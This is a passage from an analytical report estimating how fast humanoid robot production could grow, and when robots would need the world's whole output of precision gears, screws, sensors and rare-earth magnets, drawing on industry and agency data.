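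Workers would also have to assemble many more small joints per kilogram than in a car. Those joints need reducers, and present reducer output would supply only about 500,000 humanoids a year. Demand for cars is a weaker objection, because if carmakers kept half their plants for cars, robot output would fall by half, a loss of one doubling. Todd treats this as an order-of-magnitude estimate and acknowledges that the scale-up could take much longer.

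He calculates that without the car plants, doubling every year from 10,000 robots to a billion would take 17 years. He thinks AI could make the scale-up 2 to 10 times faster than past ones. His lower bound is growth of 30% a year, which many large companies have sustained and which doubles output every 2.6 years. He doesn't expect demand to limit growth, because costs in many industries fall by about 20% with each doubling of production. Ten doublings would cut the cost of a $100,000 robot to about $10,000, or 40 cents an hour if it worked around the clock for three years.

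### How fast could factories copy themselves?

All these estimates assume that people build the robots. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how fast production could grow if robots did the work.

The estimate starts with the value that factories add in a year, which is their sales minus the cost of materials they buy. In 2022, US manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. (The note has "billions", evidently a slip.) If all of that value took the form of new buildings and equipment, it would add 48% to the stock in a year and match the existing stock in about two years. The stock would double sooner, in 1.4 years, if new factories started producing at once and their output also went into building more. If 10% of the stock wore out each year, doubling would take 1.8 years.

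Davidson and Hadshar then adjust for factors the division leaves out. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, and labour makes up roughly half the cost of new equipment. But they expect the gain from running automated factories day and night to outweigh the cost of labour, and better management by AI might raise output two to four times. They estimate a doubling time of about a year or less.

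Their other method estimates how soon a humanoid would earn back its cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year, so a robot that works three times the hours and is twice as productive would be worth $240,000 a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. They consider this too fast, because a robot's price today includes only a small share of the factory's cost. If the factory's owner normally spreads that cost over ten years, doubling production in one year makes the share in each robot's price ten times as large. Building factories within weeks would cost still more. With these corrections, the doubling time is one to two years, or about a year if AI also replaces the engineers and managers whose pay is part of the robot's cost.

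Davidson and Hadshar rightly give the payback method less weight. Payback time measures how much investors want robots, but an investor who has recovered the price of one robot still needs a factory with room to build the next. Binder's $30,000 robot pays for itself in six weeks, yet his modelled economy takes about a year to double. Both of Davidson and Hadshar's methods give a doubling time of about a year, but they settle on "a few years, rather than months or decades", noting that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars each doubled about every two years.

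Manufacturing is only part of what has to grow, since factories also need steel, electricity and roads. Binder's input-output tables include these. In his calculation, each industry's output goes to three uses:

output = materials used up + replacement of worn-out capital + g × capital stock

The Von Neumann growth rate, g, is the one continuous rate at which every industry can grow together with nothing left over for consumers. Suppose an economy makes a single product, and each dollar of yearly output uses up 50 cents of materials and requires 70 cents of plant, a tenth of which wears out every year. After spending 50 cents on materials and 7 cents on replacing worn-out plant, the economy has 43 cents left for new plant, so g is 43 ÷ 70, or about 0.61 a year.

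Binder happens to get the same result for the US economy if he assumes that robot labour costs nothing and factories keep their present hours. The table shows how the rate changes as he adds more realistic assumptions.

| Assumptions | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour, present working hours | 0.61 | 14 months |
| Also paying for robots and computing | 0.56 | 15 months |
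| Also running plants as in a national emergency | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Also costlier mining and energy, and construction delays | 0.59 | 14 months |
| The same, with every plant running all 168 hours of the week | 0.95 | 9 months |

He expects an automated economy to fall between the last two rows. Working hours affect the doubling time more than the price of robots does, because robots are a small part of the capital that has to grow. Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much, the economy would double in just over two years at present working hours. Data from other rich countries give similar rates.

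These are maximum rates because they assume that people reinvest all output beyond what is needed to replace worn-out equipment. If owners consumed some of the extra output, as a standard economic model of saving predicts, the doubling times in the last two rows would become 2.2 and 1.2 years. But Binder also holds technology fixed, and better technology would speed up growth. Davidson and Hadshar think the number of robots would double only one to five times before the growth rate doubled. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings in the number of robots, and the first doubling took one year, ten doublings would take 5.4 years instead of 10.

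### Getting there from today's economy

The maximum rate applies to an economy built for growth, with far more machinery and metal production than today's. Binder models how the US could shift to such an economy, starting when robots and AI can do all work. He divides the economy into 71 industries and holds consumption at its present level. Each industry can produce only as much as its plant allows, and a planner chooses where to invest.

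Machinery and metal output double within months, because present production is small compared with what rapid growth needs. Electricity and other utilities take the longest to double, because power stations need a lot of capital and already supply the whole economy. Binder uses utility output to gauge the size of the whole economy. The table gives the years until utility output reaches each multiple of its present level, not counting construction delays.

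| Working hours | Twice | Four times | Eight times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| National emergency | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

The first doubling is the slowest, and by the third the economy grows at nearly its maximum rate. Realistic construction delays would lengthen the first doubling from 2.4 years to about four. In a simpler version of the model, investors put a fixed share of national income into a separate automated sector. Total output doubles in about five years if they invest 13%, and in about twelve if they invest 0.1%. Cutting investment 130-fold delays the doubling by only about seven years, for the same reason that a large error in robot counts hardly changes the date when robot production would need the world's whole output of a part or material.

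With emergency working hours, the number of robots in use passes 20 million around year four and reaches hundreds of millions by year eight. If the number in use doubles and 10% are scrapped each year, makers are building about 16 million a year when 20 million are in use. The reference case reaches the same level in 2035. Binder's path gets there within about four years of full automation, because a planner can direct much of the existing machinery industry to robots.

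That ease depends on Binder's model treating a robot as a mixture of 40% machinery, 30% electronics, 20% motor vehicles and 10% electrical equipment. Any machinery plant can then help to make robots, so the model can't show a shortage of one specialised part. Binder points out that his robot numbers are broadly in line with those of Denain and Rivière, who did look at individual parts. But Denain and Rivière's upper figures assume that reducer makers expand 10- to 30-fold.

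### Three doubling times

The input calculations use doubling times of six months, one year and three years. Each row below starts from 16,000 humanoids in 2025.

| Doubling time | Built in 2026 | Built in 2030 | Built in 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 64,000 | 16 million | 17 billion |
| 1 year | 32,000 | 512,000 | 16 million |
| 3 years | 20,000 | 51,000 | 160,000 |

Humanoid makers have recently doubled production every six months, and a wartime effort might achieve roughly the same for quadrupeds. No one has shown that an industry can keep up that pace for ten years. By 2035 it would mean building about two robots a year for every person on Earth, so a six-month doubling time serves as a fast extreme.

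The reference case uses a doubling time of one year to represent robots that build robots. Human workers could also sustain this pace for a few years, since it is at the slow end of what Denain and Rivière consider clearly achievable after a rise in demand.

A three-year doubling time is the average for robots of all kinds, and is a little slower than Todd's lower bound. It is already wrong as a forecast for humanoids, because makers shipped more in the first nine months of 2026 than this row shows for the whole year. The row represents a future in which humanoids stay hard to put to work and their makers' growth soon slows to the pace of the rest of the robot industry.

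## When would robots need all the precision gears and screws the world makes?

In the reference case, humanoid makers would need all of the world's present output of two kinds of precision gear in about five years, by 2030. No other robot part that Denain and Rivière counted would reach that point sooner. One of their supply figures looks too high, and correcting it would bring the first shortage forward by about a year. But gear makers can expand much faster than mines, and one gear maker already doubles its output in less than a year.

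### How the parts work

A reducer's ratio is the number of times the motor turns for each turn of the joint. At 100 to 1, a motor spinning at 3,000 turns a minute moves an elbow at the equivalent of 30 turns a minute, with nearly 100 times the motor's torque.

In a planetary gearbox, the motor turns a small central gear, which rolls several gears around the inside of a toothed ring. A frame holds these gears and drives the limb. If the ring has four times as many teeth as the central gear, the frame turns once for every five turns of the motor, and designers stack stages for higher ratios. The rolling gears share the load, but the small gaps between meshing teeth add up to a wobble at the end of a long limb.

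A cycloidal reducer has an off-centre cam that pushes a disc with rounded lobes around the inside of a ring of pins. The ring has one more pin than the disc has lobes, so each turn of the motor turns the disc backwards by one lobe. A disc with 50 lobes therefore turns once for every 50 turns of the motor. Many lobes press against the pins at once, so the gear survives shocks that would chip ordinary teeth.

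In a strain wave gear, the motor turns an oval plug inside a thin steel cup with teeth on the outside. The plug bends the cup until its teeth meet those of a rigid outer ring at two opposite points. If the cup has 200 teeth and the ring has 202, each turn of the motor moves the cup back by two teeth. This gives a ratio of 100 to 1 in one flat stage with almost no play. The cup has to flex on every turn of the motor for years without cracking, which makes the steel, the heat treatment and the shape of the teeth hard to get right.

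In a lead screw, the nut slides directly on the threaded shaft. A ball screw has steel balls that roll between the nut and the shaft, and a planetary roller screw has threaded rollers instead. The rollers touch more of the thread than balls do, so they can carry heavier loads, such as those in a leg that lifts the whole robot. Robots also need encoders, which measure the angle of a joint or motor shaft, and torque sensors, which measure how hard a limb is pushing by how much a piece of metal deforms.

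### Robot ceilings and crossing dates

Denain and Rivière put world output of planetary reducers at about 3 million a year. The humanoid in their parts list uses 6, so that output would be enough for at most 500,000 robots a year. The limit is the same for cycloidal reducers, at 2 million a year and 4 per robot. For strain wave gears, they give an output of 12 million a year and a limit of a million robots, which implies 12 per robot.

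A ceiling of 500,000 humanoids is 31 times the 16,000 built in 2025. Production that doubles every year would reach it in about five years, because log₂(31) is just under 5. The table applies the same calculation to every part with a ceiling below 5 million.

| Part | Robot ceiling (humanoids a year) | Supply ratio | Crossing date (years after 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 | 31 | 5.0 |
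| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 31 | 5.0 |
| Strain wave gears | 1,000,000 | 63 | 6.0 |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 | 78 | 6.3 |
| High-resolution encoders | 1,250,000 | 78 | 6.3 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 | 94 | 6.6 |
| Ball screws and lead screws (each) | 2,500,000 | 156 | 7.3 |
| Motion controllers | 3,750,000 | 234 | 7.9 |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 | 284 | 8.2 |

These dates fall within about three years of each other, so if one part ran short, others soon would too. The dates don't depend on optimism about robots. Smart Analytics Global's forecast for 2030 equals the reducer ceiling.

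Many other parts wouldn't run short for a long time, because manufacturers already make them in huge numbers for cars, phones and household appliances. Annual output includes tens of billions of bearings, 31 billion of the tiny silicon sensors that measure motion, and batteries with a total capacity of 2 billion kilowatt-hours. If each humanoid carried 2 kilowatt-hours, those batteries would be enough for a billion robots a year, and the crossing date would be 16 years away.

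Counting only humanoids makes the gear dates too late, because four-legged robots need gears too. Denain and Rivière's ceilings for quadrupeds imply that each has 4 planetary and 8 strain wave gears, one per joint. The 81,000 quadrupeds built in 2025 would then have used 324,000 planetary reducers, more than three times as many as the humanoids did. Together the two kinds of robot would have used about 14% of the world's output of planetary reducers. If production of both doubled every year, they would need all of it in 2.8 years. That may be too early, because the 3 million figure for world output may leave out simple gearboxes that quadruped makers build in-house.

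### Hands

The humanoid in this parts list has simple hands. Denain and Rivière estimate that reducer use per robot could triple or more if much of the industry adopted hands as complex as those of Tesla's Optimus. Tripling the use of every type of reducer lowers the ceiling to about 167,000 robots a year, cuts the supply ratio to 10.4, and moves the crossing date from 5.0 years to 3.4.

The number of gears such a hand needs is uncertain. Denain and Rivière give Optimus about 50 actuators (a motor with its gear or screw) in each hand. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* counts 50 in the hands, apparently for both together, and 28 in the body. With those 28 included, the whole robot has 78 actuators by McKinsey's count and about 128 by Denain and Rivière's, which is 3.5 to 5.8 times the 22 reducers in the simpler robot. Using one count instead of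 the other changes the estimated date by less than a year.

The extra gears, which go in the fingers, would also be much smaller than those in other joints, and Denain and Rivière doubt that existing strain wave factories could make enough of them. According to Laifual Drive's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended 30 June 2026* (2026), gears of 52 millimetres or less made up 10.6% of the 239,500 gears the Chinese company shipped in that half-year, or about 25,000. At 50 per robot, they would equip the hands of about 500 robots. Designers can instead use small planetary gearboxes in fingers, or screws that pull on tendons, but those parts are in limited supply too.

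Early buyers may not need such hands. Denain and Rivière expect demand to come first from warehouses, logistics and light manufacturing, and they note that the robotics company Physical Intelligence has done precise tasks with simple grippers. This is a good reason to use the 5.0-year date for the next few years, but a weaker one later, because robots that build robots would have to assemble small motors and plug in wiring, unless engineers redesign the parts for grippers.

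### How good are the supply figures?

Denain and Rivière think their figures for screws, sensors, encoders, controllers and motors are probably too low, because manufacturers publish little about their output. If real output is twice an estimate, robots would need all of it only a year later than calculated. McKinsey considers motors easy to obtain, since electric-car makers already buy them in huge numbers. It finds encoders widely available, though not always in versions good enough for a robot that has to balance.

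The figure for strain wave gears, in contrast, seems too high. The consultancy CIC estimates that the world market for these gears was worth 3.5 billion yuan in 2025, according to FINET, a Hong Kong financial news site. If makers sold 12 million gears, the average price was only about 290 yuan. Laifual, which has cut its prices to win customers, charged about 571 yuan per gear in 2025, according to Gasgoo's *Laifual Drive Launches IPO, Plans to List on June 30*. In the first half of 2026, each gear still cost the company 351 yuan to make.

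Laifual's market share gives a better estimate. The Bamboo Works' *Laifual seeks $147 million in Hong Kong IPO* reports that the company had 21.4% of Chinese shipments in 2025 but only 12.9% of the revenue, so the average gear sold in China must have cost about 950 yuan. At that price, 3.5 billion yuan buys 3.7 million gears. A stock-news page, *Harmonic Drive, JP3608600008* (2026), repeats a press-release figure of 2.41 million for 2024, which is weak evidence but close to the other estimate.

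The capacity of Japan's Harmonic Drive Systems, long the dominant maker, also fits a world output of a few million gears a year better than one of 12 million. Harmonic Drive's *Notice Regarding Investment to Increase Production Capacity at Ariake Plant* (2021) describes a plan to raise the capacity of the company's main plant to 220,000 gears a month, or 2.6 million a year. The second-largest maker, China's Leaderdrive, has only about 15% of the world market, according to Gasgoo's *Leaderdrive Plans Hong Kong IPO* (2026).

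At 12 strain wave gears per humanoid, an output of 2.4 to 3.7 million gears a year would be enough for 200,000 to 310,000 robots a year. Demand would then reach that output in 3.6 to 4.3 years instead of 6.0, making strain wave gears the first part to run short. Denain and Rivière's number may still be right if it includes small, cheap gears that the market researchers leave out. The choice of estimate changes which gear runs short first, but it moves the date of the first shortage by only about a year.

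### Why makers could expand

Reducers run short early because few other products need them. Most machines work well with a cheap gearbox that is heavy or has some play, so the makers of compact precision gears have stayed small. CIC's figure of 3.5 billion yuan is about half a billion dollars, while McKinsey puts venture capital funding for robotics in 2025 at $40.7 billion.

This also makes the supply easier to expand than a mine's. Gear factories need machine tools, trained people and a negligible share of the world's steel. Laifual Drive reports that it has cut the machining time for its core components to under 15 minutes with a process called gear skiving. If both toothed parts of a gear take 15 minutes each and a machine runs 8,000 hours a year, about 750 machines could do this step for 12 million gears, enough for a million humanoids. Heat treatment, bearings and testing would need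 more equipment, but the whole operation would be on the scale of a few large factories.

Denain and Rivière emphasise that gear makers, unlike chip makers, don't need nanometre precision or clean rooms. In China, suppliers, assemblers and customers are also close together, so gear makers can improve a part quickly. McKinsey is less optimistic about strain wave gears, because the tooling is expensive, only a few companies make them well, and customers take a long time to approve a new supplier.

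Recent results support both views. Laifual made 256,900 gears in the first half of 2026, 128% more than a year earlier. At that rate, output doubles about every ten months. It ran at 95% of capacity, and by the end of July it had orders for more than 400,000 gears, over six months of work at that month's capacity of 64,800. It plans to raise monthly capacity to 80,000 by the end of the year. Leaderdrive's revenue rose 39% in the same half-year.

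Harmonic Drive Systems is expanding much more cautiously. According to its annual securities report, *有価証券報告書* (2026), the company plans to spend only on maintaining capacity or improving quality at its main Japanese plants and in Germany. Its American plant is due to expand by 33% in 2026, but it makes only about a ninth of the group's reducers by value, so the group's capacity would grow by roughly 4%. The company has also replaced a sales target of 90 billion yen for the year to March 2027 with one of 100 billion for the year to March 2031, because AI robots were coming into use more slowly than it had assumed.

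The company's caution is understandable. Sales reached 71.5 billion yen in the year to March 2023, just after the date set for the Ariake expansion, then fell 22% the next year, when the company lost 24.8 billion yen. Humanoids were still a small part of the business in late 2025. *This Japanese stock is surging on positive outlook for humanoid robot orders* (Investing.com, 2025) puts the company's forecast of humanoid-related orders at 2.5 billion yen for the year to March 2026, about 4% of the 61.6 billion yen in orders it received.

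McKinsey describes the same problem across the industry. Suppliers won't build dedicated production lines while volumes are low, and robot makers can't promise the volumes that would justify them. Exponential growth makes this worse because most of the orders come late. In the reference case, humanoids use about 3% of the world's planetary reducers in 2025, 13% in 2027 and half in 2029. A supplier that waits until robots are a large part of its sales has only a year or two to expand before robot makers need everything it makes.

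### The date if output grows

Without a surge in demand, Denain and Rivière think reducer output will at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, based on makers' current plans. Quadrupling in five years means doubling every 2.5 years, a continuous growth rate of 0.277 a year. If that pace continues, the crossing date for planetary and cycloidal reducers is

ln(31.25) ÷ (0.693 − 0.277) = 8.3 years

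which is 2033 instead of 2030. CIC expects the value of the strain wave market to grow 46% a year until 2030, and at that rate the date for those gears moves from about four years to between eight and ten. Falling prices would mean even faster growth in the number of gears. But the forecast presumably already includes orders from humanoid makers, so it can't serve as independent evidence that supply will keep up with them.

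Denain and Rivière consider a 10- to 30-fold expansion of gear supply plausible after a surge in demand, which would allow 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030. A 30-fold increase over five years means almost doubling every year, about as fast as robots grow in the reference case. The crossing date would keep moving later for as long as gear makers sustained that growth.

If reducer output quadruples by 2030 and output of other parts stays fixed, robots would need all the torque sensors the world makes after 6.3 years and all the planetary roller screws after 6.6, both before they need all the reducers. McKinsey gives reasons to expect output of these parts to grow slowly. Sensors that measure force and torque in all directions need careful calibration with little automation, and car factories have no use for them. Roller screws come from a small group of specialists such as Sweden's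 SKF, with long delivery times and few substitutes, although Leaderdrive has now started making them. Robot makers could do without some torque sensors by estimating the load from the motor current, which is less accurate. Legs that carry heavy loads are harder to build without roller screws.

### Simpler gears

Designers can also change how the gears are made. The German supplier Schaeffler has finished testing strain wave gears for humanoids and expects to make them at scale from 2027, according to The Robot Report's *Schaeffler plans to mass produce gearboxes for humanoid robots in 2027* (2026). Schaeffler forms the metal into shape, while other makers cut the teeth out of solid metal, which takes time, according to humanoid.guide's *Schaeffler targets 2027 for humanoid gearbox production*. Harmonic Drive Systems agreed in September 2026 to develop a resin version with another Japanese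 company, NPR-Riken, according to Daiwa Investor Relations' list of company announcements. Resin teeth would probably carry less load than steel ones, so they might suit fingers and wrists better than hips.

A more drastic option is to use lower gear ratios. A planetary gearbox with a 10-to-1 ratio is much easier to make than a strain wave gear with a 100-to-1 ratio, but the motor has to supply ten times the torque to lift the same arm. A motor's torque depends largely on how much magnet and copper it contains, so a robot with simpler gears needs bigger motors and more rare-earth magnets.

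## When would robots need all the world's rare-earth magnets?

In the reference case, humanoid makers would need the world's whole output of neodymium and praseodymium, the main rare earths in magnets, in about 12.5 years, around 2037. They would need all the dysprosium and terbium, which help magnets withstand heat, at about the same time. This is some seven years after the first gear shortage. Estimates of the magnet mass per robot differ by more than a factor of two, but this moves the dates by only about a year. The seven extra years may still be too few to open enough mines, which take much longer to open than gear factories.

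### What the magnet contains

A neodymium-iron-boron magnet is mostly iron, and the iron provides most of the magnetism. Neodymium keeps that magnetism pointing in one direction. Without neodymium, the opposing field from a motor's coils would soon reverse the magnetism in parts of the magnet, and the motor would lose torque. Boron helps form the crystal structure in which neodymium can do this. Praseodymium behaves almost exactly like neodymium, so refiners often sell the two as a mixture, NdPr, which makes up more than a quarter of a typical magnet's weight.

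Heat makes the magnetism easier to reverse, so magnet makers replace some of the NdPr with dysprosium or terbium. These two "heavy" rare earths resist reversal better but make the magnet slightly weaker. Alden, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, counts each kilogram of terbium as 2.5 kilograms of dysprosium because terbium protects the magnet that much better. Terbium is also over four times as expensive. In 2025, terbium oxide was $1,010 a kilogram and dysprosium oxide was $239, according to *Rare Earths (Heavy)*, Johnston's (2026) summary for the US Geological Survey.

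Manufacturers grade magnets by the heat they can withstand, up to 120°C for H-grade and 150°C for SH-grade. Robot makers don't disclose which grades they use. Alden assumes an even split between these two because the coils in one company's joint motors can reach 155°C, and the magnets run cooler than the coils. According to a US Department of Energy table, a kilogram of H-grade magnet contains 28 grams of dysprosium and a kilogram of SH-grade magnet contains 42 grams. Alden halves both amounts because manufacturers can now concentrate dysprosium along the boundaries of the magnet's crystal grains, where the magnetization tends to start reversing. That leaves an average of 17.5 grams of dysprosium and about 283 grams of NdPr per kilogram of magnet.

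The magnet grade is a guess, and it affects how much of the heavy rare earths robots would need. Magnets one grade higher would contain up to 50% more dysprosium, so robots would need all the world's dysprosium output about seven months sooner. If robot makers bought magnets made without the dysprosium-saving treatment, they would use twice as much dysprosium and run short a year sooner.

### How much magnet a humanoid needs

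Alden finds that published estimates range from 2 to 4.5 kilograms of magnet per humanoid and attributes the difference to gearing. Western makers tend to use high-ratio strain wave gears. Chinese makers can buy magnets cheaply and tend to use quasi-direct drives, which pair a large motor with very little gearing.

Using more magnets makes sense for a company that can't get enough precision gears. If every robot used 4.5 kilograms of magnets instead of 2, robots would need the world's whole output of NdPr after 12.0 years instead of 13.2, which is still long after gears run short.

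Trade forecasts imply similar amounts. Argus Media's *China's NdFeB output capacity to grow on strong demand* cites market participants who expect 890,000 humanoids in 2030, using about 3,200 tonnes of magnets, or 3.6 kilograms each. It puts current demand, apparently for 2025, at under 35 tonnes. Spread over 16,000 robots, that is at most 2.2 kilograms each. This figure may be lower because many of the humanoids sold so far are small.

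The magnet mass in each robot could also rise as robots gain joints. The research firm Adamas Intelligence, in *The mountains of metals needed for 10 billion humanoid robots*, counts about 36 motors in the average humanoid and expects the number to approach 78. If magnet mass grew in proportion, a robot with 3.25 kilograms today would need 7 kilograms, and the dates would come 1.1 years sooner. The increase is likely to be smaller, because many of the new motors would go in the hands, and Alden notes that hands hold only a modest share of the magnet mass.

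### How much the world produces

Alden puts the neodymium and praseodymium (NdPr) sold in 2024 at about 87,000 tonnes and, using International Energy Agency (IEA) data, dysprosium at 2,700 tonnes and terbium at 800. The total, about 90,000 tonnes, agrees with the IEA's *Rare Earth Elements* (2026), which projects that demand for the four elements will grow by a third between 2024 and 2030, to more than 120,000 tonnes. The dysprosium and terbium figures are the least certain because Myanmar mined over 40% of the world's supply of both in 2024, and the IEA describes the country's mining sector as largely informal and underreported.

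China mined 270,000 of the 390,000 tonnes of rare-earth oxides produced in 2025, the United States 51,000 and Australia 29,000 (Johnston, *Rare Earths*, 2026). These US Geological Survey figures cover all rare earths together.

Figures for finished magnets are less reliable. Two come from listings by MarketPublishers, a seller of market research. *Global Nd-Fe-B Magnet Supply, Demand and Key Producers, 2026-2032* gives sales of 315,000 tonnes of Nd-Fe-B magnets in 2025, and *The Global Rare Earth Magnets Market 2026-2036* puts demand for all rare-earth magnets at about 385,000 tonnes. At 283 grams of NdPr per kilogram, 315,000 tonnes of magnets would contain about 89,000 tonnes of NdPr, slightly more than the world sold for all purposes in 2024. The metal supply therefore allows about 315,000 tonnes of magnets at most, and 385,000 tonnes is probably too high.

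### Robot ceilings and crossing dates

The table gives the robot ceiling and the reference-case crossing date (in years after 2025) for robots containing 2, 3.25 and 4.5 kilograms of magnet.

| Input | World output (tonnes a year) | Low use (2 kg of magnet) | Central use (3.25 kg) | High use (4.5 kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished magnets | 315,000 | 158 million; 13.3 years | 97 million; 12.6 years | 70 million; 12.1 years |
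| NdPr | 87,000 | 153 million; 13.2 years | 95 million; 12.5 years | 67 million; 12.0 years |
| Dysprosium alone | 2,700 | 77 million; 12.2 years | 47 million; 11.5 years | 34 million; 11.1 years |
| Dysprosium and terbium | 4,700 (as dysprosium) | 134 million; 13.0 years | 82 million; 12.3 years | 59 million; 11.9 years |

Each robot contains 0.57 to 1.3 kilograms of NdPr and 35 to 79 grams of dysprosium. Magnet makers can use terbium in place of dysprosium, so the combined supply of the two better indicates when a shortage would begin than dysprosium supply alone, unless other industries keep the terbium. Dysprosium and terbium together run short within a few months of NdPr.

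Alden calculates that 10 million humanoids a year would use about 12% of the heavy rare-earth supply. This implies a ceiling of about 83 million robots a year, or 12.3 doublings from 2025, but the calculation uses the same inputs as the table, so it only confirms the arithmetic. Adamas Intelligence provides a more independent check. It calculated that 10 billion humanoids would take 186 times the world's yearly output of neodymium magnets, so one year's output would be enough for 54 million robots, a level the industry would reach 11.7 years after 2025. In February 2026 its managing director gave S&P Global (2026) a looser figure, "more than 100 times", which puts the ceiling below 100 million robots and the date less than 12.6 years after 2025.

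Adamas Intelligence made the calculation to show how unrealistic 10 billion robots by 2040 would be. It expects less than 1% as many humanoids, but still forecasts in *Rare earths* that robotics will become the largest user of neodymium magnets by 2040.

Counting four-legged robots as well as humanoids would bring every date in the table forward by about 1.4 years, if production of both kinds doubled every year. Four-legged robots have about 12 joints, a third of the average humanoid's 36, so they might contain about 1.1 kilograms of magnet each. The 81,000 built in 2025 would then have used 88 tonnes, more than the 52 tonnes in that year's humanoids. Drones and robot vacuum cleaners contain magnets too, but their numbers double only about every three years, so in 12 years they would grow 16-fold while humanoids grew 4,000-fold.

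### What happens on the way to the ceiling

Robots could strain the supply of magnets in some countries long before they need the world's whole output. *Managing critical-material risks for drones and robotics* (Ku and colleagues, Princeton University, 2026) covers 18 materials at production volumes of 1 million and 10 million units a year. The next table applies Alden's central amounts per robot to humanoids at those two volumes. Lynas of Australia and MP Materials of the United States refine most of the NdPr produced outside China, about 7,800 tonnes a year.

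| Humanoids built per year | Year in the reference case | Share of world NdPr | Share of NdPr refined outside China | Share of world dysprosium and terbium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2031 | 1% | 12% | 1% |
| 10 million | 2034 | 11% | 118% | 12% |

If robot makers could use only NdPr refined outside China, they would run short 3.5 doublings sooner than if they could use the whole world's supply. Refining limits that supply more than mining does, since mines outside China and Myanmar already produce about 16,000 tonnes of NdPr a year. China's export controls are a separate risk from total supply, and they have already raised prices abroad. According to the IEA, dysprosium and terbium cost about five times as much in Europe as in China.

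Electric cars show that rare-earth supply can keep up with a fast-growing new use. Sales rose from 300,000 in 2014 to over 17 million in 2024, according to the IEA, and the cars' share of demand for the four magnet elements rose from under 1% in 2015 to 9%. Total demand for those elements doubled over roughly the same period, and supply grew faster. But car sales doubled about every 1.7 years. If humanoid production doubled every year, it would go from using 1% of the world's NdPr to using all of it in less than seven years.

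Alden estimates that electric cars already use as much heavy rare earth as 26 million humanoids would, even though a car contains only about 1.4 kilograms of magnet on average. Car motors run hotter than humanoid motors, so their magnets need about 2.8 times as much heavy rare earth per kilogram. In the reference case, humanoids would match the cars' present use after 10.7 years and need the entire supply less than two years later.

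Robot makers could probably outbid many current buyers. At the 2025 prices that Johnston gives, the NdPr and dysprosium oxide for one robot cost about $90. Even if those prices rose tenfold, the oxides would cost only 3% of the price of a $30,000 robot. An analyst told S&P Global in February 2026 that the price of NdPr had doubled since July, to over $120,000. The article gives this price per kilogram, but it is evidently per tonne. Carmakers can afford higher prices too, so makers of loudspeakers and household appliances would probably be outbid first.

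### Can mines keep up?

If NdPr output grew 4.8% a year, the rate implied by the IEA's projection to 2030, humanoids would need all of it in 13.5 years instead of 12.5. Raising output faster than that would take a long time, since mines that opened between 2020 and 2024 had taken 17.9 years on average, according to S&P Global. A company that began a new mine when humanoids reached 1% of NdPr demand would have 6.6 years before they needed the entire output.

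The IEA expects mines outside China to produce more than 50,000 tonnes of the magnet elements a year by 2035, if companies complete existing and announced projects. The increase of about 34,000 tonnes over current production equals two-fifths of world NdPr output and would delay the crossing by about half a year. Much of the new ore would still go to China to become magnets, because refining capacity elsewhere would reach less than 40,000 tonnes and planned output of metals, alloys and magnets only about 18,000 tonnes. The IEA estimates that covering all demand outside China would take about $60 billion of investment over a decade, which is small compared with the sales of cars and electronics that depend on these magnets.

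China might be able to expand faster, because its output depends partly on government mining quotas, which officials could raise within a year. The 270,000 tonnes that Johnston lists for China is the quota, unchanged since 2024. But China would also need more plants to separate the extra concentrate. Separation is slow and complicated because the rare earths are chemically so similar. Plants have to mix the dissolved metals with solvents through dozens to hundreds of stages, each of which separates the elements only slightly.

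### The balance problem

Every deposit contains a mixture of rare earths in fixed proportions, so miners can't extract neodymium or dysprosium alone. Mines produced 380,000 tonnes of rare-earth oxides in 2024. The NdPr sold that year, converted to oxide, was about a quarter of this and the dysprosium about 0.8%, ignoring the small part that came from recycled scrap. At this average mix, each extra tonne of dysprosium oxide would mean mining about 120 tonnes of other rare-earth oxides.

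Most of the rest is cerium and lanthanum, which refineries and glass polishers use. Johnston gives 2025 prices of $1.71 a kilogram for cerium oxide, $1.00 for lanthanum oxide and $69 for NdPr oxide. The four magnet elements make up about half the tonnage sold but 96% of its value, according to the IEA. A mine therefore has to recover nearly all its costs from the magnet elements, and a rise in the price of dysprosium alone does little to expand dysprosium supply.

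The problem is less severe for robots than the 0.8% suggests. The world sells about 18 times as much NdPr as dysprosium and terbium combined, and Alden's typical robot needs 16 times as much, so robots would use the two groups in nearly the proportions that miners now supply. Ten million robots would take 12% of the world's supply of the heavy elements and 11% of its NdPr. Alden argues that a robot boom would shift demand from heavy elements towards NdPr, which Western companies already produce. Robots do need more NdPr relative to heavy elements than electric cars do, but not more than the ratio in world supply.

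Miners can also choose deposits with a better mix of rare earths. The clays that supply most of the world's dysprosium also occur in Brazil, and mining them can cost less than mining hard rock. Miners wash the metals out with a salt solution instead of crushing rock, but this can contaminate groundwater, and the IEA is less certain how far companies could expand clay mining. As Alden points out, clays rich in heavy elements also contain plenty of NdPr, while hard-rock mines yield only traces of dysprosium. Opening clay mines to relieve a dysprosium shortage would therefore also increase the NdPr supply. Brazil's Serra Verde mine, the only significant source of heavy rare earths outside Asia, aims to produce 6,400 tonnes of mixed oxides a year by the end of 2027, less than 2% of world output.

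The surplus of rare earths that magnets don't need would grow much larger after the crossing date. Building a billion humanoids a year would take about 920,000 tonnes of NdPr. To supply that at the present mix, miners would have to produce roughly 4 million tonnes of rare-earth oxides, nearly three-quarters of it surplus. Much of it would be waste, some of it radioactive, because these ores often contain thorium and uranium. This would make each robot's magnets more expensive, but it probably wouldn't stop production, since the metals now cost about $90 per robot.

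### Weaker magnets and motors without magnets

Designers can cut dysprosium and terbium more easily than NdPr. After China's controls of April 2025, some magnet makers began using gadolinium or holmium instead. Magnets with little or no heavy rare earth are already between pilot and commercial scale, and would suit robot joints that stay cool. According to the IEA, Japan's total rare-earth demand is nearly 30% below its 2010 level, after government programmes helped companies redesign motors following an earlier supply shock.

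Replacing NdPr costs more performance. The table uses the IEA's figures for energy product, in megagauss-oersteds (MGOe), the usual unit.

| Option | Rare earths needed | Energy product (MGOe) | Main drawback in a robot |
|---|---|---|---|
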